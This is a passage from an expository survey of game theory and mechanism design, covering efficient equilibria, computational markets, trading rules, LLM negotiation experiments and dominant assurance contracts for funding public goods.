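The new payoff is 0 if the agent's action is a best response and negative otherwise. In an equilibrium everyone gets 0, so no outcome can be better for anyone. In any other outcome at least one agent gets less than 0, so an equilibrium dominates it. The Pareto optimal outcomes are therefore exactly the equilibria, as long as the game has an equilibrium in fixed actions.

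Not every game has an equilibrium in fixed actions. In a penalty kick, suppose the kicker gets 1 and the goalkeeper −1 if they choose different sides, and both get 0 otherwise. In every outcome, one of them would rather switch sides. After the subtraction, one gets 0 and the other −1 in every outcome, so all four outcomes are Pareto optimal and none is an equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) note that a large random game has an equilibrium in fixed actions with probability of about 63%, or 1 − 1/e. In the remaining 37%, the subtraction cannot make the equilibria and the Pareto optima coincide.

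The designer gains nothing even where the subtraction makes the equilibrium Pareto optimal. In the helping game, the subtraction removes the benefit of being helped, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven's construction did, and leaves the same payoffs as at b = 0. Neither agent helps, as before, and that outcome is now Pareto optimal. But if the world utility is still the sum of the original payoffs, it remains 0 instead of 4.

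The extreme-case argument fails here because the system is no longer weakly trivial. When the agents go from both helping to neither helping, their adjusted payoffs rise from −1 to 0 while the original world utility falls from 4 to 0. The designer could restore weak triviality by defining world utility as the sum of the adjusted payoffs, but that would only change how the designer measures the outcome.

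The minimum-effort game has a similar problem. After the subtraction, every student gets 0 in each of the seven equilibria where all choose the same effort, so all seven are Pareto optimal. The adjusted payoffs no longer show that everyone would prefer the equilibrium with the highest effort.

### Wolpert and Tumer's measure of intelligence

Wolpert and Tumer use the same reasoning in another part of their survey. They define an agent's *intelligence* in a given outcome as the share of its possible actions that would have given it a payoff no higher than the action it took, with the others' actions held fixed. The designer can give some actions more weight than others. In the minimum-effort game, a student who chooses 6 when the lowest effort among the others is 4 earns $0.80. Four of the seven possible efforts (1, 2, 6 and 7) earn no more than that, so with equal weights the student's intelligence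 is 4/7.

If every action has some weight, an agent's intelligence is 1 when it plays a best response and lower otherwise. Every agent therefore has an intelligence of 1 in a Nash equilibrium. If the game has such an equilibrium, it Pareto dominates, in terms of intelligence, any outcome in which some agent's intelligence is below 1, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes that are Pareto optimal in the agents' intelligences. Wolpert and Tumer apply this to mixed strategies, where a finite game always has an equilibrium.

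As with Candogan and colleagues' adjustment, the proof works because each agent's score has a maximum that the agent reaches only by playing a best response. This maximum does not depend on the agent's payoff. For example, two agents that help each other each have an intelligence of 1/2 and a payoff of 2, but if neither helps, each has an intelligence of 1 and a payoff of 0.

Wolpert and Tumer connect intelligence with world utility by calling a system *coordinated* if a change can lower world utility only when it lowers some agent's intelligence. Every equilibrium of such a system has the highest possible world utility, by the same argument as in the extreme case. But they point out that traffic is generally not coordinated. If drivers behaved as though there were metering lights when there were none, their intelligences would be lower, because each would be passing up a quicker trip, yet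 traffic would flow better. If world utility is the sum of payoffs, the helping game is coordinated only when b is at most 1, which is also the range in which its equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

### Opposed and shared interests

In a *constant-sum* game, the agents' payoffs always add up to the same amount. The penalty kick and the helping game at b = 1 are examples. One agent can gain only if another loses, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including every equilibrium. The equilibria and the Pareto optima are therefore the same outcomes only if every outcome is an equilibrium. With two agents, that happens only if the payoffs never change. Pareto optimality is of little use to a designer here, since it rules out no outcomes. But if the world utility is the sum of the payoffs, it is the same in every outcome, so the designer loses nothing whichever one occurs.

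Games of *common interest* are at the other extreme. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* defines them, for two agents, as games in which one pair of payoffs is better for both agents than every other pair. The agents can receive different payoffs. For example, both might get 9 if they both choose the first of two actions and 7 if they both choose the second. If they choose differently, the agent who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 8.

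The outcome with payoffs (9, 9) is the only Pareto optimal one. It is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can get more than 9. In common-interest games every Pareto optimal outcome is an equilibrium, so Wolpert and Tumer's conclusion holds and the best outcome for the system is among the equilibria. But (7, 7) is an equilibrium too, since an agent that switches alone gets 0. The agents may well prefer the second action, which guarantees each of them 7.

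| Type of game | Some equilibrium is Pareto optimal | Every equilibrium is Pareto optimal | The sets coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs depend only on own action | yes | yes | yes |
| Constant sum | yes, though perhaps only with randomizing | yes | only if every outcome is an equilibrium |
| Common interest | yes | not always | only if no equilibrium pays less |

Without such a structure, it may be hard to tell whether a game has even one good equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) considers two-agent games in which both agents have the same options and every payoff is 0 or 1. Even for these games, it is NP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives the agents at least a certain total payoff, or gives each of them at least a certain amount.

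### Why efficient equilibria are rare in smooth games

When agents choose from a continuous range and payoffs vary smoothly, a simple argument suggests that most equilibria are inefficient. Suppose two agents each choose a number and are in an equilibrium away from the ends of their ranges. If an agent changes its number by a small amount t, its own payoff falls by only an amount on the order of t², because its number was already optimal. The same change usually affects the other agent's payoff in proportion to t. Both agents therefore gain if each moves slightly in the direction that helps the other. The exception is when one agent's number has no marginal effect on the other's payoff, which would be a coincidence.

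In *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, Dubey (1983) proved this for any number of agents. In almost all games with smooth payoffs, an equilibrium can be Pareto optimal only if at least one agent is at a corner of its range of strategies. "Almost all" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn any exception into a game where the result holds, and that the result still holds after any further change that is small enough.

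Dubey illustrates the theorem with two agents who jointly pick a point in a square. The first chooses the horizontal coordinate and the second the vertical one, each between 0 and 1. Each agent has an ideal point and loses the squared distance between it and the chosen point. Suppose the first agent's ideal point is (0.2, 0.8) and the second's is (0.8, 0.2). Each sets its own coordinate to its ideal value, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2), where each loses 0.36. At (0.5, 0.5) each would lose only 0.18. The Pareto optimal points are those on the line segment between the two ideal points, and the equilibrium is on that segment only if the two ideal points share a coordinate.

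Corners are different because a small change in payoffs need not move an agent away from one. If both ideal points have negative coordinates, both agents want both coordinates to be as low as possible. The point (0, 0) is then the only equilibrium and the only Pareto optimal point, and stays so if the ideal points shift slightly. Equilibria and Pareto optima can therefore still coincide after a small change in payoffs, but in this example that requires the agents to want the same thing.

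### Equilibria in which agents randomize

In a finite game, a mixed strategy is a point in a continuous range whose corners are the fixed actions. Dubey's theorem therefore implies that in almost all finite games, an equilibrium in which every agent randomizes is not Pareto optimal. For example, the only equilibrium of Harsanyi's game is Pareto dominated.

*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti and colleagues, 2015) describes the exceptions for two agents. If both agents randomize among all their actions in a Pareto optimal equilibrium, all the outcomes of the game lie on a downward-sloping straight line when plotted by the agents' payoffs. The agents' interests are then directly opposed, as in a constant-sum game. If they use only some of their actions, the same is true of the outcomes those actions can produce.

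Braggion and colleagues mainly study *strong* Nash equilibria, in which no group of agents can change its strategies together so that all its members gain. They prove that games with a strong equilibrium in which any agent randomizes have zero volume in the space of all payoffs. In such games with three or more agents, chance may sometimes lead the agents in a strong equilibrium to an outcome that is worse for all of them than another equilibrium.

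Because these cases are rare, checking for them can be faster. Deciding whether a game has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, so some games are probably very hard to check. But after small random changes to the payoffs of a two-agent game, an algorithm by Braggion and colleagues needs only polynomial time on average.

### Random games

Equilibria in fixed actions have a better chance of being Pareto optimal. Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, presents results from a 1998 model by J. E. Cohen in which every payoff of every agent is an independent random draw. If two agents have m actions each, the probability that an equilibrium in fixed actions is Pareto optimal among such outcomes is

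∫₀¹∫₀¹ m²xᵐ⁻¹yᵐ⁻¹[1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)]^((m−1)²) dx dy.

Here x and y are the agents' equilibrium payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each is the highest of m random draws, which explains the factors in front of the bracket. An outcome that differs from the equilibrium in only one agent's action cannot dominate it, because that agent would get a lower payoff. This leaves (m − 1)² outcomes, each better for both agents with probability (1 − x)(1 − y).

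When each agent has two actions, the probability is 8/9. It is about 80% with three actions and falls towards 60% as the number of actions grows. For any fixed number of agents, it stays above 1/e, or about 37%.

The Nash equilibria and the Pareto optima are exactly the same outcomes much less often. In random games with two agents and two actions each, this happens with probability 35/144, or about 24%, counting only equilibria in fixed actions. In most of these cases, one outcome is best for both agents and is the only equilibrium.

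Giving the agents identical payoffs makes a typical equilibrium less likely to be Pareto optimal. If both agents get the same random payoff in each outcome, only the highest payoff in the table is Pareto optimal, but any payoff that is the highest in its row and column is an equilibrium. With m actions per agent, the probability that an equilibrium is Pareto optimal is (2m − 1)/m², which is 75% for two actions and 19% for ten. With ten actions there are about 5.3 equilibria on average, and only one of them is Pareto optimal.

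In Cohen's model, as the number of agents grows and each has the same number of actions, the probability that an equilibrium in fixed actions is Pareto optimal approaches 1. This is less encouraging for large systems than it looks, because it is mostly due to the fact that when there are many agents, almost any change harms at least one of them. With two actions each, n agents have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and the probability that any given one dominates a typical outcome shrinks roughly like e⁻ⁿ, which is faster than 2ⁿ grows. Almost every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, whether or not it is an equilibrium, while the average number of equilibria in fixed actions is only one.

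## Trading in which nobody accepts a loss

Agents' interests conflict again in a market, because two agents cannot both hold the same good. Even so, Wolpert and Tumer's main example of guaranteed payoffs is the computational market, where programs trade resources such as memory or computing time. In one such market, the temperature controllers in a building bid to buy and sell warm and cool air, which evened out the temperature.

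### The starting position as a floor

Wolpert and Tumer assume that each agent's utility depends only on the goods it holds when trading ends, and that trading neither creates nor destroys goods. An agent that refuses every trade keeps its goods, so it can guarantee itself its starting utility, eᵢ. If the agents accept only trades that are certain to benefit them, then

G = F(u₁, …, uₙ) ≥ F(e₁, …, eₙ).

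When no agent accepts a loss, the earlier floor inequality applies, with the starting utilities as the guaranteed amounts. So world utility never falls below its starting value, even if the agents trade clumsily and the market never reaches an equilibrium.

The trades have to be certain, so Wolpert and Tumer add contracts. Suppose two agents each own something worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other. If each decides separately whether to hand it over, they are playing the helping game, and neither hands it over. Under a contract that takes effect only if both deliver, they choose between gaining 2 each and gaining nothing.

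The floor also requires that agents care only about their own goods. If one agent sells another a noisy machine, both may gain while a neighbor loses more than their combined gain, and the trade does not need the neighbor's consent. Wolpert and Tumer also note that computational markets rely on some central communication and control, which they wanted to keep to a minimum.

### When two-party swaps run out

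The floor does not show how far trading will raise world utility above its starting value. Trading may stop early if agents deal only in pairs, as in an example from *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities* (Goldman and Starr, 1982). Three agents hold one unit each of two goods and value them as follows.

| Agent | Holds | Value of a unit of A | Value of a unit of B | Value of a unit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
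| 1 | A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B and C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C and A | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 wants agent 3's unit of A and could spare its unit of B, but agent 3 has no use for B. The other two pairs have the same problem, so no swap between two agents benefits both. But all three gain if agent 1 gives B to agent 2, agent 2 gives C to agent 3, and agent 3 gives A to agent 1. Each agent's utility then rises from 3 to 4, and the sum rises from 9 to 12, the highest possible.

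Money solves the problem here. If each agent also has a few coins that everyone values at 1 each, agent 3 can sell its unit of A to agent 1 for 1.5 coins, and both gain 0.5. Two more sales of this kind complete the circle, and each agent ends up 1 better off, as in the three-way exchange.

Feldman (1973), in *Bilateral Trading, Processes, Pairwise Optimality, and Pareto Optimality*, studied trading of this kind. As Goldman and Starr restate his theorem, an allocation that no two agents can improve on is Pareto optimal if every agent holds some of the same good and at least one agent wants more of it. The shared good works like money because each agent can price everything else in it. The same is true of the allocation if a single dealer holds some of every good. If the dealer lacks at most t − 2 goods, trades among groups of up to t agents are enough for Pareto optimality.

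### Which deals are enough

These theorems are about goods that agents can divide. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, consider indivisible goods and allow deals of any size. For trading without money, they assume that agents accept any deal that makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. Each such deal raises the sum of utilities, and there are only finitely many allocations, so trading must stop. It can only stop at a Pareto optimum, because moving to an allocation that dominates the current one would be an acceptable deal.

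The sum of the agents' payoffs may still be below its maximum. If the owner of an item values it at 4 and another agent values it at 7, the owner will not give it away. If the agents can use money, the other agent can pay 5.5 for the item, and both gain 1.5.

In general, payments can make a deal acceptable exactly when the deal raises the sum of the utilities. If the sum rises by D, payments among the n agents can leave each of them better off by D/n. Payments cancel out across the agents, so a deal that doesn't raise the sum can't benefit everyone involved. Any sequence of acceptable deals therefore ends at the highest possible sum, as Tuomas Sandholm proved in 1998 for agents that exchange tasks. The agents can make the deals in any order, and each deal raises the sum even if trading stops early.

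But a deal may have to include several items at once. In another example from Endriss and colleagues, one agent holds two items that are worth 7 to it together, but 2 and 3 separately. A second agent values each item at 3 and the pair at 8. If the first agent sold one item, it would lose 4 or 5 in value and the second would gain only 3, so no price would suit both. Selling both items for 7.5 benefits each agent by 0.5.

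No limit on the size of deals is safe in general. Take any deal that does not split into separate deals among different agents. Endriss and colleagues prove that for some utilities and starting allocation, the agents cannot reach the highest sum without making exactly that deal. This is true even if each agent only distinguishes between good and bad bundles. Smaller deals are enough only when the utilities are simple:

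| Deals and utilities | Where trading ends without money | Where trading ends with money |
|---|---|---|
| Deals of any size, any utilities | a Pareto optimum | the highest sum |
| One item at a time, values of items add up | possibly short of a Pareto optimum | the highest sum |
| One item at a time, values add up and each is 0 or 1 | the highest sum | the highest sum |

The results with money assume that the agents always have enough of it to pay each other.

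If world utility is the payoff of the worst-off agent, refusing all losses may block deals that would raise it. Suppose agent A values its own item at 3 and agent B's at 12, while B values its own item at 7 and A's at 5. A swap would raise the lower payoff from 3 to 5, but B refuses without money to compensate it. Endriss and colleagues therefore consider agents that accept a deal whenever it raises the lowest payoff among those taking part. Trading then ends with the highest possible payoff for the worst-off agent. World utility never falls during trading, but agents no longer have individual guarantees, and B's payoff drops from 7 to 5 in this example.

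### Fixed prices and the welfare theorems

General equilibrium theory is Wolpert and Tumer's example of the extreme case in which every payoff is guaranteed. In that theory, every good has a price, and each agent sells what it starts with and buys the goods it likes best among those it can afford. Prices are in equilibrium when total demand for each good equals its supply.

Two theorems connect such equilibria with Pareto optimality:

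- *First welfare theorem.* If agents always want more, every market equilibrium is Pareto optimal. An allocation that dominated it would have to cost more in total at the market prices, since any agent that could afford something better would already have bought it. But the total stock of goods has only one value at those prices.
- *Second welfare theorem.* If agents' preferences are convex (roughly, they like mixtures at least as much as extremes), any Pareto optimal allocation is a market equilibrium for some starting allocation.

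In a small example economy, two agents share 10 apples and 10 pears, and an agent with x apples and y pears has a utility of √(xy). The first starts with 8 apples and 2 pears, and the second with 2 apples and 8 pears, so both start with a utility of 4. In equilibrium, one apple trades for one pear, and each agent ends up with 5 of each fruit and a utility of 5.

While the prices hold, an agent knows what it will get from each purchase it can afford, as in the extreme case. But the guarantees depend on the prices being right. If an apple cost two pears, the agents would want to buy 15 pears between them, and there are only 10. Somebody has to find the equilibrium prices, and in the theory a central auctioneer does this.

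Even at the right prices, the Nash equilibria and Pareto optima do not coincide, although they do in the extreme case. The Pareto optimal allocations are those in which each agent has as many apples as pears, and the utilities then add up to 10. An allocation with utilities of 3 and 7 is Pareto optimal, as is one with 5 and 5, but it is not an equilibrium here because the first agent can afford a better bundle. The proof for the extreme case relied on an agent being able to take its best action without affecting anyone else, which is not possible here because the stock of fruit is fixed and one agent can only have more if another has less.

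So the market reaches one of many Pareto optima, and the world utility plays no part in determining which one. Wolpert and Tumer make this point and add that work on computational markets rarely addresses it. They suggest distorting the agents' perceptions of their utilities or starting goods so that the market reaches an outcome with higher world utility.

The second welfare theorem allows the designer to change the starting goods. To reach utilities of 3 and 7, the designer could start the first agent with 5 apples and 1 pear and the second with the rest. But this lowers the first agent's guaranteed utility from 4 to about 2.2. Wolpert and Tumer also note that changing the starting goods requires a central process.

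### Trades at a wrong price

Wolpert and Tumer see a further problem in markets where prices change over a series of trades. Suppose that before the price settles, the first agent sells one apple for two pears. It now has 7 apples and 4 pears, with a utility of 5.29. The second agent has 3 apples and 6 pears, with a utility of 4.24. Both gain from the trade, so neither has a reason to refuse it.

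But if the world utility is the payoff of the worse-off agent, it can no longer reach its maximum of 5. That would require both agents to have a utility of exactly 5, and the first agent already has 5.29 and will not accept less. Since the utilities cannot add up to more than 10, the second agent can get at most 4.71. World utility cannot fall when no agent accepts a loss, but the same rule keeps it from reaching its maximum, because each gain raises the minimum an agent will accept.

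Trading may also never begin. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (Riane, 2026) proposes an alternative to the standard theory. In its model, agents set their own prices and state how much they want to buy from and sell to each other agent. The smaller of the buyer's and the seller's stated amounts changes hands. If all agents state zero, no agent can bring about a trade alone, so not trading is always a Nash equilibrium. The two agents with the apples and pears would both stay at 4. Riane proves that equilibria with trade also exist whenever some circle of trades would benefit the agents in it.

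Both welfare theorems fail in this model. Equilibria need not be Pareto optimal, and agents may be unable to reach some Pareto optimal allocations by trading from their starting allocation. Endriss and colleagues avoid the problem of agents failing to trade by assuming that any deal the agents would accept eventually goes ahead.

### Random traders

An experiment suggests that refusing losses can be enough to capture most of the gains from trade. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that announced random prices in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both announce prices and trade when these meet. A buyer could not pay more than the good was worth to it, and a seller could not accept less than its cost. With this restriction alone, the markets achieved close to 100% of the possible gains. They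 concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' intelligence or motives.

Even if every agent refuses to trade at a loss, the total gain can fall well short of the maximum. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which eleven buyers value a good at $0.75, $1.00 and so on up to $3.25, eleven sellers have the same range of costs, and each agent can trade once per round. The maximum total gain is $7.50, which is reached when the six highest-value buyers trade with the six lowest-cost sellers. If each buyer instead trades with the seller whose cost is $0.25 below the buyer's valuation, where there is one, all ten trades benefit both sides, but the total gain is only $2.50. If agents could resell the good, further trades would raise the total to the maximum, as in Endriss and colleagues'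 theorem.

The double auction makes such poor matches less likely. Buyers with high valuations can bid more and sellers with low costs can ask for less, so they tend to trade first. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results but finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed detail of the market protocol.

Gode and Sunder's simulations produce efficient trades, but the main criticism disputes that prices converge to the equilibrium price. Critics also find the rule against trading at a loss unnatural, because a buyer's spending limit normally depends on how much money it has, not on what the good is worth to it.

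### Language models as traders

Large language models can now trade on behalf of people and firms, but nothing in their design guarantees that they will refuse a loss. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested whether models refuse losses in 9,840 negotiations between pairs of them. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, and the buyer knew more about demand. The prompts gave the models the formulas for their profits.

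The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6% and the strongest in 0.0%. For the strongest models, the guarantee held in practice without outside enforcement. For weaker ones, Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking the profit before a contract takes effect, which would work much like Gode and Sunder's restriction.

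Even when neither side accepts a loss, they still have to divide the gains. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The models needed about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. If later gains count for less, this delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gains.

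In Struski and colleagues' double auction, the main problem was too little trade. Their prompts forbade the models to trade at a loss, although the market itself allowed it. The table gives averages over ten runs of five rounds each. The efficient number of trades is six.

| Model | Trades, first round | Trades, last round | Share of gains, first round | Share of gains, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
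| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 6.2 | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.1 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47% | 67% |

Most of the models' offers improved on the previous one by only a cent. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed, and rounds often ended before that happened. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. An agent that never trades cannot lose, so agents that refuse losses can still capture very little of the possible gain. Gode and Sunder's random programs may have done better partly because they did not hold out for a better price.

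Two other tests found different trading behavior. *The Automated but Risky Game (2025)* found that in consumer negotiations, buyer models with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their budget. A model that stays within budget can still make a losing trade if the budget exceeds the good's value to the user. Some other buyers kept demanding reductions after the seller had stated its lowest price, so the negotiation stalled. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders (2025)* placed models in experimental asset markets where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models usually traded close to the asset's fundamental value.

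### Private valuations

Holding out for a better price is not just a flaw of particular models. When agents know only their own valuations, it can be rational, and some beneficial trades then fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with a single object and one possible buyer. Each knows its own valuation but only the probabilities of the other's. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value within each range can occur, no trading procedure can meet all of these conditions in equilibrium:

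1. Neither agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own valuation.
2. The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
3. No outsider subsidizes the trade.

The first condition is weaker than Wolpert and Tumer's guarantee because it allows an agent to lose in some cases, as long as it does not lose on average. Requiring that nobody ever lose therefore cannot make efficient trade easier.

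Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one procedure, both agents name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with valuation s then asks for (2/3)s + 1/4, and a buyer with valuation b offers (2/3)b + 1/12, so they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no procedure without a subsidy does better on average. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these have the smallest gains, so the agents still capture 84% of the total gains.

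A fixed price of 1/2 is simpler. Each agent trades only if it gains at that price, so neither can lose, and neither can benefit from misrepresenting its valuation. But the agents capture only 75% of the possible gains, because they miss every trade in which both valuations are on the same side of 1/2.

Full efficiency requires a subsidy. For example, the buyer could pay the valuation that the seller reports, while the seller receives the valuation that the buyer reports. An agent's own report affects only whether the trade happens, so it does best to report honestly. Each agent gets the entire gain from the trade, and an outsider pays the difference between the two prices. This subsidy averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

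Efficient trade may be possible without a subsidy if only a few valuations can occur. Suppose the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with equal probability. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both agree, the outcome is efficient and nobody loses.

The limit also matters less to a designer who programs all the agents. Wolpert and Tumer point out that such a designer can program the agents to report their valuations truthfully, and so does not need auctions or other devices to elicit honest reports. This does not work if the agents have different owners who each want a better price.

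## Refunds, cost shares and other rules designed to guarantee a minimum

Unlike goods sold in a market, streetlights and dikes benefit everyone nearby, including people who paid nothing. Economists call such things *public goods*. The rules for funding them often include a guarantee, such as a refund if too little money comes in.

Suppose three people each value a project at 30, and it goes ahead only if all three pledge 20. Anyone who does not pledge gets 0, because the project then fails. What a person gets by pledging depends on the rule:

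| Rule | If both others pledge | If they do not both pledge |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | 10 | −20 |
| Refund if the project fails | 10 | 0 |
| Refund plus a bonus of 5 if it fails | 10 | 5 |

Without refunds, it is a strict equilibrium for nobody to pledge, because anyone who pledged alone would lose 20. With refunds, pledging is safe, but an agent who pledges alone gains nothing, so it is still an equilibrium for nobody to pledge. With the bonus, each agent does better by pledging, whatever the others do, so all three pledge and get 10 each, which is Pareto optimal.

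In the minimum-effort game, the least productive action carried the guarantee, which drew students towards it. Here the bonus guarantees at least 5 for the action that the group needs. The organizer pays nothing, because the project succeeds and no bonus is due.

### What refunds achieve on their own

*Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyzes refunds in a game where people can contribute any amount towards a streetlight. If the contributions cover its cost, the group gets the streetlight. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. Everyone knows how much the streetlight is worth to each person.

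Their benchmark is the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group of agents could improve on for its members using only its own resources. If the valuations add up to more than the cost, the core consists of the outcomes in which the contributions exactly cover the cost and nobody pays more than their valuation. All of these are Nash equilibria, because a person who paid less would lose the streetlight and one who paid more would waste the extra.

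But there are also bad equilibria. If the streetlight costs 1 and two people each value it at 0.6, both may contribute nothing, since either would have to pay the full cost to change the outcome. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out in two steps:

1. They remove dominated strategies. Offering more than 0.6 is never better than a smaller offer and sometimes worse, so neither person does it. An offer below 0.4 then cannot secure the streetlight, and a higher offer is at least as good.
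2. They require the remaining equilibria to survive a small probability of mistakes by the other agents.

The remaining equilibria produce exactly the outcomes in the core. Both steps matter. Contributing nothing would survive the second step alone if the other person's most likely mistake were to pay the full cost.

So refunds can make every equilibrium Pareto optimal, but only if people avoid dominated strategies and expect others to avoid them too. The two people may also disagree about how to split the cost, because any split in which neither pays more than 0.6 is in the core.

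The result does not extend easily to projects of variable size. Suppose two people each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and the two streetlights cost 1 and 1.3. The second is worth building because its total value is 1.4. But if contributions add up to 2.3, at least one person is paying 1 or more. That person gains by paying 1 less, since they lose only the second streetlight, which they value at 0.7. So if everyone contributes once and the money buys as many streetlights as it can, no equilibrium is efficient. Bagnoli and Lipman restore efficiency by collecting contributions in successive rounds, but this requires stricter assumptions about how people play.

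### Paying a bonus when the project fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for not contributing, using the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident may hold back because too few others will help and the effort would be wasted, which Tabarrok calls the assurance problem. A resident may also free ride, expecting the others to finish the dike anyway. Even people who would never knowingly free ride can face the assurance problem if they do not trust each other to contribute.

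A refund removes the risk of wasted effort, and requiring everyone's participation removes the chance to free ride. Yet many bad equilibria remain, because when at least two people hold back, none of them can make the project succeed alone. Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria in a group of 25.

His solution, the *dominant assurance contract*, adds the bonus. An organizer offers a contract to each of N people. Those who accept pay a price S if at least K people accept, and receive a bonus F if fewer do. If K = N and S is below everyone's valuation, accepting is the dominant strategy, as in the example with three people.

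Participants may gain little from the contract. A profit-maximizing organizer requires everyone to accept and sets the price just below the participants' valuation, so nearly the whole gain goes to the organizer. The bonus can also be tiny, because any positive amount makes accepting a dominant strategy. Tabarrok expects competition between organizers to push the price down towards each person's share of the cost.

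### When the project does not need everyone

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) presents the contract as a solution to the public good problem, using the example of a donor who pays $80 for a good worth $100. The reasoning assumes that the donor gets nothing without donating. This is true if the project needs every donor, but many projects can succeed without one of them.

If a fourth person also values the project at 30 and the rules still require only three pledges of 20, pledging is no longer dominant. When the other three pledge, the fourth gets 30 by not pledging and only 10 by pledging. In every equilibrium in fixed actions, three people pledge and one free rides. These outcomes are Pareto optimal, but each person would prefer to be the free rider, and the rules do not determine who it will be.

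If they cannot coordinate, they may all randomize in the same way. The bonus then helps without solving the problem:

| | Refund only | Refund plus a bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that each person pledges | 60% | 66% |
| Probability that the project succeeds | 48% | 58% |
| Average payoff per person | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Average profit of the organizer | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The organizer makes a profit because all four sometimes pledge, which brings in 20 more than the project costs. With the bonus, the organizer loses most of this profit by paying people when the project fails. Refunds alone still leave an equilibrium in which nobody pledges, and the bonus removes it.

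If people who do not pay can be excluded, as with a toll bridge, accepting the contract is a dominant strategy for any K, because a person who rejects it gets nothing whether the project succeeds or fails.

### Unequal and unknown valuations

A fixed price can cause a worthwhile project to fail. In the group of three, suppose one person values the project at only 15. The total value is 75 and the cost is 60, but this person will not pledge the fixed price of 20. The other two still pledge, the project fails, and the organizer owes them 10 in bonuses.

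Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, lets people choose how much to pledge and makes the bonus proportional to the pledge. Suppose the bonus is 25%. The only equilibrium in fixed actions is then for the three people to pledge 24, 24 and 12:

- If the pledges fell short, anyone could earn a larger bonus by pledging slightly more, so the total rises until it reaches 60.
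- At that point each person compares the project with the bonus. A person who values it at 30 and pledges 24 gains 6 if it succeeds and receives a bonus of 6 if it fails. Anyone pledging a larger share of their valuation would prefer the project to fail and would reduce their pledge.

Everyone pays the same fraction of their valuation, which economists call paying *Lindahl prices*. Anyone who values the project at 30 gets exactly 6 by pledging 24, whatever the others do, and the person with the lower valuation can secure 3 in the same way. These guarantees add up to 15, the project's entire net value, so the guaranteed minimum for the sum of payoffs equals its maximum, and no stronger guarantee is possible.

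The organizer needs to know the total valuation to choose the right percentage, but not each person's valuation. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, state that the project always goes ahead in equilibrium if the total of the possible bonuses does not exceed its net value. In this example, a bonus of 30% could cost up to 18, which is more than the project's net value. The three would then pledge at most about 57.7 in total rather than see the project fail.

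If the organizer knows only the probabilities of different valuations, much of the benefit disappears. Tabarrok considers valuations uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a project that costs nothing, so providing it is always efficient. With 101 people, a profit-maximizing organizer requires 51 acceptances and sets terms that only people with valuations above 1/2 accept, so the project fails half the time.

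The organizer's expected profit is 1/2 × 51 × (probability that exactly 51 people accept), or about 2, although the group values the project at about 50 on average. The profit rises only with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok describes, because the probability that exactly the required number accept shrinks as the group grows. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions.

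The size of the bonus does not affect this profit, as long as the price changes with it. A price of 0.5 with a bonus of about 0.5 is as profitable as a price of 0.07 with only a refund. The bonus is still useful because it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody accepts.

### Fear of loss and free riding in experiments

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested which of the two motives matters more. They compared two variants with a standard game in which contributors lose their money if too few people contribute. One variant added a money-back guarantee, which protected contributors from this loss. The other added a "fair share" rule, which made everyone pay if enough people volunteered. This rule left the risk of loss but removed the gain from free riding.

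In three replications, the money-back guarantee worked no better than the standard game, while the fair-share rule increased contributions significantly. Dawes and colleagues had expected the guarantee to be unstable because free riding becomes more attractive if people believe that the guarantee will persuade others to contribute. The participants' expectations of each other gave this explanation some support, but did not account for the whole result.

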